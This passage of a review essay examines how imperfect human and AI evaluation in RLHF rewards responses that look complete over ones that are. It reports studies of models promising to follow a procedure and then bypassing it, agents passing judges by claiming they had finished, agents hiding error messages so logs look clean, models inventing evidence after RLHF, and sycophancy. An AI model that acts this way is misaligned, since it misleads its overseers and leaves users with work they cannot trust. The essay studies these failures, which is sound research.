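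*Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was a small first attempt at the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

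Those reviewers were not maintainers, and they looked at very few submissions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written to address 95 reported issues. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written what.

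The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. Standards may have risen since then, the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and taste probably played a part. They rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections seem to have been about minor problems.

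METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. A rough 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap at about 16 to 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap remains large across the range.

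The tests' errors were mostly false positives, as the tests seldom failed code that maintainers would have accepted. In a small, non-randomised check by METR, maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests on 27 issues and would have accepted it on only one.

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor. The first two are clear failures. Poor code is harder to classify, since it includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions. Maintainers who expect to work on the code for years need it to be readable, even if the person reporting a bug never mentions it. But another maintainer might have accepted the same code.

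METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems, which suggests that the prompts did not include enough about the projects' requirements. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR did not test paid annotators, but an annotator who doesn't know a project's conventions would have trouble applying them.

### Failures that users don't report

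Complaints can be good evidence of unmet intent because users know what they wanted, but Potts and Sudhof (2026) argue in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that most failures produce no complaint. They studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024.

They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it, such as a correction, a complaint or a repeated request. One type is the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it. A general explanation of break clauses would be a silent mismatch if the tenant read it and left without saying anything.

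The study found a failure in 63% of conversations. Of the failed conversations, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both. The silent mismatch was one of the three most common types, all more common than visible failure. It was especially associated with creative writing, where users may find it hard to say what they want. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that the code doesn't work.

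The 79% figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so no later message could show an objection. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The most common type of failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before reaching their goal. A satisfied user also stops replying, so an outside reader has to decide from the response alone whether the user got what they needed.

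That outside reader was a language model. Three models first marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "the AI missed the intent". Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the conversation from a short report of those signals, without seeing the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it gave the highest agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on whether and how a conversation had failed. Kappa was 0.84, compared with 0.62 when the two models read the conversations directly.

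The higher figure is limited evidence of accuracy because both models read the same report and could agree even if the report was wrong. On the signal for missed intent, kappa was only 0.55. The models also had to infer each user's intent from the conversation, which is all that a human annotator would have had. The 79% is therefore a model's estimate of how often users stayed silent, which the users never confirmed.

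Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, respond to 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original responses to under 10% for the newer models, although Opus 4.6 judged some of its own responses. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was inevitable because users never saw the new responses.

The signals suggest that models now handle unclear requests better. The share of responses marked as going ahead without asking for clarification fell from 39.5% in the original conversations to 21.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The annotating models agreed poorly on this signal (kappa of 0.21), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

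### When a model promises to follow a procedure

A requester may care how a model works as well as what it produces. An auditor, for example, might want a model to open every file separately so that it doesn't skim. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested this kind of instruction with 50 files and a tool that could process them all in one batch. Shin compared what the models said they would do with logs of the tools they used:

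compliance gap = share of sessions with a promise to comply − share of sessions with actual compliance

Six models from 2024 and 2025 each had ten sessions in the default condition, and none followed the procedure in any session. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow it in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it each time.

These failures were easy to reduce. Shin gives "check these files" as an example of the default wording. An explicit order not to read the files in a batch raised compliance to at least 90% for four of the six models, though GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. In other experiments, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from zero to 75%, and a single mid-session correction worked in all 30 sessions with the default wording. The 0% figure describes these older models' default behavior, and newer models may behave differently.

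Compliance also varied with the procedure. Models complied in 97% of sessions when they had to record a reason for each decision, but in only 4% when they had to mask personal data before analysing it. Annotators can see recorded reasons in the output, but it may not show whether masking came before analysis. Shin attributes the difference in compliance to training that rewards visible text. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the experiments didn't vary the models' training.

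Shin asked ten volunteers without relevant expertise to classify 29 items as genuine, partial or false compliance, to test whether people could tell what a model had done. The volunteers were meant to see only the models' text, so Shin excluded one who had information about the tools used. The other nine agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.13. The model had followed the procedure in 15 items, and the volunteers' majority verdict was wrong on all 15.

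Guessing would have done better, since a majority verdict chosen at random from three categories would have missed all 15 compliant sessions only about once in 440 attempts. The volunteers must have shared a reluctance to call a session compliant, perhaps because the task made them suspicious. This systematic error is the opposite of the false positives that do most harm in training. The result also covers only compliant sessions, so it doesn't measure how often people believe a false promise.

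Six language models read the same text and classified 40% to 53% of the items correctly on average, with a best score of 60%. Shin calls these results preliminary and compares them with the 33% expected from random guessing. But if 15 of the 29 items were compliant, a model could score 52% by calling every item compliant, so the scores are weak evidence that the text contained useful clues.

### What text can reveal about conduct

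Shin argues that the volunteers' difficulty was unavoidable, based on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality:

I(conduct; verdict) ≤ I(conduct; text)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An annotator who sees only the text has only its clues to how the model behaved. More time or expertise may help them use those clues but can't add new ones. If a model would write the same response whether or not it followed the procedure, the right-hand side is zero and no reader can do better than guess.

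The right-hand side is greater than zero if the text varies with what the model did. Suppose a model opens the tenant's annex half the time, and lists the inspection deadline in 80% of the summaries it writes after opening the annex and in none of the others. An annotator who knows what the annex says and sees the deadline in the summary can be sure that the model opened the annex. If the deadline is missing, the chance that the model opened it falls from one in two to one in six.

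Shin's theorem is about what remains unknown after the best possible prediction from the text:

remainder = conduct − expected conduct given the text

By construction, this remainder averages zero for every text, but the text may still predict conduct very well. Shin's proof also assumes that the remainder has the same distribution for every text. The lease example breaks this assumption because no uncertainty remains when the summary lists the deadline, but some remains when it doesn't. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model opened the annex, the assumption holds only if the text always settles the answer or never gives any information about it.

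The inequality is correct, but measuring how much real responses reveal takes experiments. This experiment had a single author, nine volunteers and 29 items.

Responses probably reveal more about some procedures than others. The inspection deadline shows that the model had access to the annex, but the summary could look the same whether the model read every page or only searched for the word "must". In METR's 2025 study, the model found the original developer's solution online several times. A copied solution can pass the same tests as one the model wrote itself, so METR checked how the model had worked and excluded these attempts.

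### Annotators who can see what the model did

Annotators can judge an AI system's conduct much more directly when they have a record of it. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 sessions of AI agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently reviewed each session, including every screenshot and action and the agent's stated reasoning. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the session together and decided.

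The annotators applied a strict rule about procedure, failing any agent that gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. An annotator who saw only the final answer could not apply this rule, because a lucky guess and a properly checked answer can be identical.

The record was not enough to settle every case. The researchers selected 284 especially difficult sessions, and the annotators had disagreed on most of them, so they must have disagreed on at least 14% of the full set. Some failed sessions looked very much like successful ones. The annotators' accuracy is also unknown, because the researchers used the verdicts of the annotators and senior reviewers as the correct answers.

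These results can't be compared directly with Shin's. Shin's volunteers chose among three categories and judged whether a model had followed a particular method, while the OSReward annotators mainly judged whether an agent had completed its task. A cleaner experiment would show all annotators the same sessions and give only half of them the log.

Reading a full record also takes time. The project took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes for each session in the final set. That includes senior reviews and a second check of difficult sessions, so each annotator probably spent less than 16 minutes on a session. This is still much longer than the five minutes some paid annotators described.

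Sun and colleagues then tested 27 models as judges of the same sessions. Each model received the agent's actions, its stated reasoning, and the last five screenshots. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time, but it accepted 11% of the failed sessions overall and 30% of those in the difficult subset. Across all 27 models, accepting a failed session was three times as common as rejecting a successful one.

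The judge models seem to have relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. Removing the agent's actions and stated reasoning changed 22.7% of their verdicts. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. An agent that stopped too early could therefore pass by claiming it had finished, and accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge.

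## What systematic errors in judgment teach a model

If developers trained an agent on verdicts that accept its own account of its work, it would earn reward for claiming to have finished, whether or not it had. The general argument for expecting such results has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Annotators verify responses incompletely.
2. Their mistakes favour features that a policy can produce, such as a confident tone or a tidy list.
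3. The reward model learns these mistakes from the labels.
4. Optimisation finds the responses that benefit from them.
5. Training therefore rewards apparent fulfilment over actual fulfilment.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, and there is a fair amount for the second. But the argument depends on how large each effect is, because the conclusion could still be false if every premise were true only to a small degree.

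### How much checking is enough

Training will favour complete responses as long as annotators catch enough omissions, even if they miss some. An example with invented numbers shows how many might be enough.

Suppose one lease summary lists all five deadlines, while another reads more smoothly but lists only four. If the annotator notices the gap, the complete summary wins 90% of the time. If not, it wins only 40% of the time. With a detection rate of d, the complete summary's overall chance of winning is:

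P(complete wins) = 0.9d + 0.4(1 − d) = 0.4 + 0.5d

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this chance into a reward gap, which is positive when the complete summary scores higher.

| Detection rate | Complete summary wins | Reward gap | Wins a majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 41% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 59% |

If annotators catch 30% of omissions, they miss most of them, but the complete summary still gets the higher reward. The incomplete summary gets the higher reward once the detection rate falls below 20%, the break-even rate.

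The break-even rate depends on how annotators choose. If those who notice the gap consider it minor and pick the complete summary only 60% of the time, the rate rises to 50%. If the two summaries read equally well, so that annotators who miss the gap choose at random, the rate is zero, so any detection helps.

Measured detection rates vary widely. Clinicians who were looking for omissions found about half of them, while Hosking and colleagues' annotators caught at most about 9% of the factual errors in authoritative responses. These figures come from different tasks, and the break-even rate for real comparisons is unknown, so we can't tell from them which response training usually favours.

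Voting makes the result worse when detection is below the break-even rate. At a 10% detection rate, the majority of five independent annotators picks the complete summary only 41% of the time, and a reward model trained on their majority verdicts would learn a gap of −0.38 instead of −0.20. There is also a 41% chance that at least one of the five notices the omission. A vote usually discards that finding, but if the annotator told the others before anyone chose, each would pick the complete summary about 60% of the time.

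### Chance mistakes that lean one way

One objection to the second premise is that annotators' errors may be random. Whether an annotator opens the annex could depend on how tired they are or how long the previous task took.

Random errors would cancel out over many labels. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors that tend to push judgments in one direction can survive averaging, even when annotators make them independently. They suggest that an annotator's mood and attention could cause such errors, but report no new data on annotators.

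Even if an annotator skips the annex by chance, missing an omission can only favor the summary that left something out. This bias could be balanced if annotators wrongly suspected complete summaries of omissions about as often, but someone who hasn't opened the annex has little reason to suspect either summary.

The error must also favour behaviour the policy can produce, and the policy can easily agree with the user. If the tenant had written that she was fairly sure she could leave in March, an annotator who hadn't read the annex might prefer a response that agreed with her.

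Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that annotators might reward it because agreement may seem more supportive, or because they may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, but they did not test this.

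### Whether a reward model can improve on its labels

A reward model learns from many annotators' choices, so it could learn that completeness matters from the cases where they noticed an omission and apply this to cases where they missed one.

Suppose half of the comparisons involve two-page leases, for which annotators notice 80% of omissions, and half involve long leases, for which they notice 10%. With the same win rates as before, the complete summary wins 80% of comparisons in the first group and 45% in the second, or 62.5% overall. A reward model that distinguishes summaries only by whether they are complete would fit this overall rate and score the complete summary 0.51 higher for every lease. It would therefore be more accurate than its annotators on long leases, where they choose the complete summary less than half the time.

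However, a reward model that also used the lease's length could predict the labels more accurately by learning a gap of −0.20 for long leases. Training rewards the model for predicting annotators' choices, so a more capable reward model may learn their systematic errors more precisely.

Reward models can also exaggerate a weakness in their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of responses designed to isolate superficial features. The models disagreed with the majority of human annotators in 39.4% of evaluations. In the training data, these features also appeared at different rates in the responses people chose and the ones they rejected, which gives a reward model a pattern to learn.

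Telling a judge to avoid a bias may not keep that bias out of the reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between responses, guided by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because an AI model made these choices, the result doesn't show how people would respond to the same guidance. The researchers also fitted a version that could not give positive weight to undesirable behaviours, but this fix requires developers to know which behaviours to list.

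### What optimisation does with a small gap

A reward gap of 0.20 is small, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues use a standard formula for ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty. Suppose the policy starts by producing the complete and incomplete summaries equally often, and the gap favours the incomplete one by 0.20. Training raises the incomplete summary's share to 55% at β = 1 and to 88% at β = 10. If annotators had noticed 30% of omissions instead of 10%, the gap would have favoured the complete summary by 0.20, and training at β = 10 would have reduced the incomplete summary's share to 12%.

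This supports the main objection to the fourth premise, which is that doing the task may be the easiest way to earn a high score. A policy that can already find all five deadlines may lose little by listing them. If it almost never leaves one out before training, there are also few incomplete responses for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favour correcting a user's mistaken belief over agreeing with it. They added a mistaken belief to questions and had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and gave the correcting responses a higher average score on most of the others.

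The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. They didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to particular human labels, so the experiment is better evidence about optimisation than about annotators' mistakes.

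Training on a reward model that favours correct behaviour on average may still make correct behaviour less common. Suppose half of a policy's summaries are complete, 45% have a hidden omission, and 5% have a glaring one. Annotators prefer a summary with a hidden omission to a complete one 60% of the time, but prefer one with a glaring omission to a complete one only 1% of the time. The average reward is slightly lower for incomplete summaries than for complete ones because annotators punish glaring omissions heavily. After training at β = 1, glaring omissions almost disappear, but summaries with hidden omissions grow from 45% to 57% of the total and complete summaries become less common.

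A developer who looked only for glaring omissions would see a clear improvement. Correcting a known bias could also look like an improvement, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward can redirect optimisation towards another.

The objection that a model can score well most easily by doing the task is weakest when the model can't do it. For example, a model that can't reliably find the deadlines in a long annex may be able to raise its score only by making its summary look more complete.

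### When annotators see only part of what happened

In the deadline example, chance determines whether an annotator notices an omission. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models what annotators infer about the parts of an AI system's work that they can't see.

In their model, s is the full sequence of states that the system passes through while it works, and G(s) is the true value of that sequence to the annotator. The annotator sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file. From these, they form a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence s′ that could have happened. Their estimate of the value is the average under that belief:

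G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

Annotators choose between sequences based on these estimates, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model learns the estimates, G_obs, up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average estimated value (J_obs in Lang and colleagues' notation), but annotators want the policy with the highest average true value (J).

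An annotator's estimate can be too high or too low:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases average overestimation and has a higher J_obs, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone. A policy shows overjustification if it reduces average underestimation but has a lower J. The annotator then has a more accurate picture of the work, but the work is worse. They illustrate this with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

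The main theorem says that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the RLHF policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

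The theorem describes the form any failure must take. It doesn't show how often RLHF fails or how much value is lost.

### Hidden errors in a log

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on graphics chips. The annotator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so the log looks the same whether the CUDA installation failed or the agent never tried it.

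The table uses values from one of their experiments. The annotator thinks there is a 50% chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure.

| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | One success and one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
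| The agent doesn't try to install CUDA | One success | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible has an average true value of 3.5, and the annotator estimates it correctly. An agent that hides errors has a true value of only 3, but the annotator estimates it at 4.5 on average. Training therefore favours hiding errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

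The annotator in this example is already quite suspicious. With these values, hiding errors stops benefiting the model only when the annotator thinks a log that shows no errors is more than 83% likely to hide a failure.

Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, and the annotator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but it leaves a silent log, so the annotator estimates its value at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the annotator estimates this correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that usually fails. The agent does worse work to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

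In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the annotator would prefer not to read. If the chance of success is 50%, training favours skipping the installation when the annotator is 90% sure that no message means success, but favours the detailed log when the annotator is only 10% sure.

A lease summary could fail in the same two ways. A tidy list of four deadlines might lead an annotator to believe the model had read the annex. If the model instead filled its 200 words with page references as evidence that it had read the annex, it might have no room to answer the question about March.

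### What the model assumes

Lang and colleagues assume a single annotator with fixed values who calculates expected values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. They acknowledge that real people don't judge this way, but they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also requires that the same states always produce the same observations. It describes the best policy under the learned reward, and real training may not reach that policy.

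The model also leaves out cases where the agent directly shapes what annotators see by reporting on its own work. This is a significant gap for language models because their responses often include their own account of what they did.

Seeing only part of the work isn't always harmful. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the annotator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about what they see. Such an annotator would know how often the model skips the annex and would discount its tidy lists accordingly. The researchers call this unrealistic, and the annotator would have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

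Overestimation also doesn't prove that training chose the wrong policy. In one of the paper's examples, the annotator overestimates a policy that is the best available. In another, training selects a policy that is better than the annotator thinks, but a different policy would have been better still. Researchers who find that people overrate a trained model therefore need to measure separately whether the model's work got worse.

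If developers knew annotators' beliefs exactly, they could account for them when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators in four versions of the installation examples, and the method led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors, because the annotator's choices were not enough to distinguish the value of a successful installation from the value of one with error messages turned off.

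Real annotators are also unlikely to hold beliefs about whole sequences of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that people think in features, such as "the robot is holding the ball" or "the proof is correct". The true value of the work is then the sum of the features' strengths, each weighted by how much the annotator cares about that feature. The annotator's estimate is the same sum, calculated from the strengths they believe are present.

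This version also covers annotators who can see everything but misjudge it. Someone may have every line of a mathematical proof but lack the skill to tell whether it is correct. An annotator who has the whole lease but only five minutes to read it could also misjudge it.

### Beliefs about what a system can do

Annotators' beliefs about a system's ability may also change which behaviour they prefer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated self-driving cars.

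Participants recruited through Prolific compared 15 pairs of videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and the other drove more cautiously. Before judging, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the one who favoured caution more. The researchers call this a small effect, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

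The analysis included 46 people per group, out of 259 who took part, and used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos could have changed which answers people felt confident about, so excluding the other answers may have affected the result. Seeing a crash could also make people value safety more without changing their view of the car's ability. However, GPT-4's ratings of participants' written comments did suggest that the crash video lowered their opinion of the car.

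Annotators' beliefs about an agent can affect the policy it learns, even when their goals are right. Dandekar and colleagues used preferences from simulated annotators to train simulated agents to cross a grid beside a cliff. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 on average when the annotator knew this, but 3.5 when the annotator wrongly assumed that it moved at random half the time. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, though not at every level of randomness.

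The driving study suggests that annotators may bring expectations about a system to their judgments, although it asked people to choose between behaviours they could see and didn't test whether they trusted work they couldn't see. An annotator who has seen a model produce many seemingly good summaries may be more willing to assume that its latest list of deadlines is complete. That would be sensible if the earlier summaries had been carefully checked, but not if they had only looked good.

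### Requests with many requirements

Lang and colleagues note that as AI systems take on more complex tasks, people need more time to evaluate everything the systems do. If annotators' time doesn't grow at the same rate, they can check a smaller share of what each request requires.

Suppose an annotator can check half of a request's requirements by reading the response, which takes one minute each, but has to consult a source for the other half, which takes eight minutes each. The annotator has 12 minutes and does the quick checks first.

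| Requirements | Time to check everything | Visible requirements checked | Other requirements checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 minutes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | 18 minutes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | 36 minutes | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 16 | 72 minutes | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When a request has 16 requirements, half of them have no direct effect on the annotator's choice. A policy with limited space or effort can then raise its score by neglecting that half and doing better on the half that annotators check.

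Random spot checks would slow this shift. Suppose the smoother response fails exactly one of the less visible requirements, and an annotator has time to check only one, picked at random. With four such requirements, the annotator finds the failure 25% of the time, which is enough to favour the complete response under the win rates in the deadline example. With five, the annotator has no preference on average, and with six or more, the smoother response gets the higher reward.

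A rubric can also give more weight to what a response includes than to the faults it avoids. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria, but length had no such relationship with criteria that reward the absence of a fault. A policy trained on this rubric could therefore raise its score by adding material, and would gain much less by avoiding faults.

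However, meeting a requirement the annotator can see may depend on work the annotator can't see. To answer the tenant's question about March correctly without guessing, a model has to read the annex, where it will also come across the inspection deadline. An annotator who spends five minutes checking that answer indirectly rewards reading the annex, though a model that guessed correctly would earn the same reward.

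## Whether training on fallible judgments makes models misleading

Testing whether RLHF made a model more persuasive requires people to judge the same model before and after training. Comparing finished models, as Hosking and colleagues did with Llama 2, can't show this. Wen and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (released in 2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) and found that people accepted many more wrong responses after training. Other researchers later examined their code and found that the question-answering models had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the cause of the increase is in dispute.

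### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers, which let them compare people's verdicts with the true reward. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every automatic test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

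The models were small and are now long out of date. For question answering, the researchers used two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's verdicts on similar answers, and the other was general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated annotators with a rule. Annotators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this rule and annotators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between annotators.

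Thirty-five annotators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had already dropped ten recruits from each group for poor work, such as agreeing blindly with the model. The remaining annotators earned more for correct verdicts.

Annotators had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the full passage. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of an average passage in that time. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They judged responses to 250 questions sampled from each data set, without knowing whether each response came from the model before or after RLHF.

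| Setup | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The sampling method implies roughly 100 such questions per setup, so each increase has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points. Even the smallest increase, 18 points in programming, is unlikely to be due to chance.

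After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, annotators did worse than chance at judging whether its responses were right. This is partly because the scoring counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which made it an error whenever the response was right.

Correctness barely changed, so the other figures indicate where the extra approval went. Annotators' errors are either wrong responses they approved or right ones they rejected. As shares of all responses, it follows that:

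change in wrong responses approved = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) / 2

Assuming correctness didn't change, the share of responses that were wrong but approved rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three setups, while total approval rose by 6, 9 and 14. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong responses. With the task-specific reward, annotators also approved fewer correct responses than before.

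### What made the wrong responses convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but annotators often found what it invented before training irrelevant or nonsensical. One argument from before training started by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Its arguments were more consistent after training. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and an annotator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The model also quoted real sentences that didn't support its answer, which could mislead even an annotator who looked them up.

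Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an annotator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so annotators had to rely on their tests. One of these programs passed every test the annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet its annotator easily found the mistake.

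Annotators don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained models' responses. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both versions, but this is weaker evidence of equal effort because the limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend.

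The results aren't due to a few gullible annotators either. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of annotators in the three setups, with p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The third result is borderline and based on only ten people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct, and had annotators judge the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The researchers conclude that flaws in the training reward led the models to exploit people's weaknesses.

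This comparison is less informative for question answering because the reward for true correctness ignored the argument. Annotators often found the resulting arguments so unconvincing that they answered "unsure". The result shows that rewarding persuasive arguments makes them more persuasive, which would be true whatever mistakes annotators make. The programming comparison is better controlled because both rewards came from tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass.

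### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study, which they had planned to build on. They first reran the original code for question answering with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting model published with the original study already chose B 88.5% of the time.

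Chandna and colleagues then found that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. That is like handing someone the first three pages of the 28-page lease and asking for every deadline. They used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened passage still contained enough to answer the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient. These are a model's estimates, but GPT-4o correctly answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions when given the full text.

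On these estimates, a model that got every answerable validation question right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The original model scored around 52%, so training could add only about five points, unless the wording of the questions gave the answers away. A large rise in correctness would therefore have been surprising.

The reward model had even less information, because the code never gave it the passage. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it or recognise the right answer. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer either.

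Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both models. To fit the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also told the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to 50% in the original. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. The 36% figure may include unfinished responses, since guessing between two answers would give 50%, but the gain is large in both sets of figures.

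To find out how much of this came from the passages, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the short passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text mattered for learning the task. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling as the reward rose.

Withholding the text again didn't bring the reward hacking back, which complicates their claim that it was "entirely due to" the missing text. The new model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, but they didn't test the two separately. The instructions described a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. If the checker was working in this run, it could have made invented quotations less rewarding even though the reward model couldn't see the passage.

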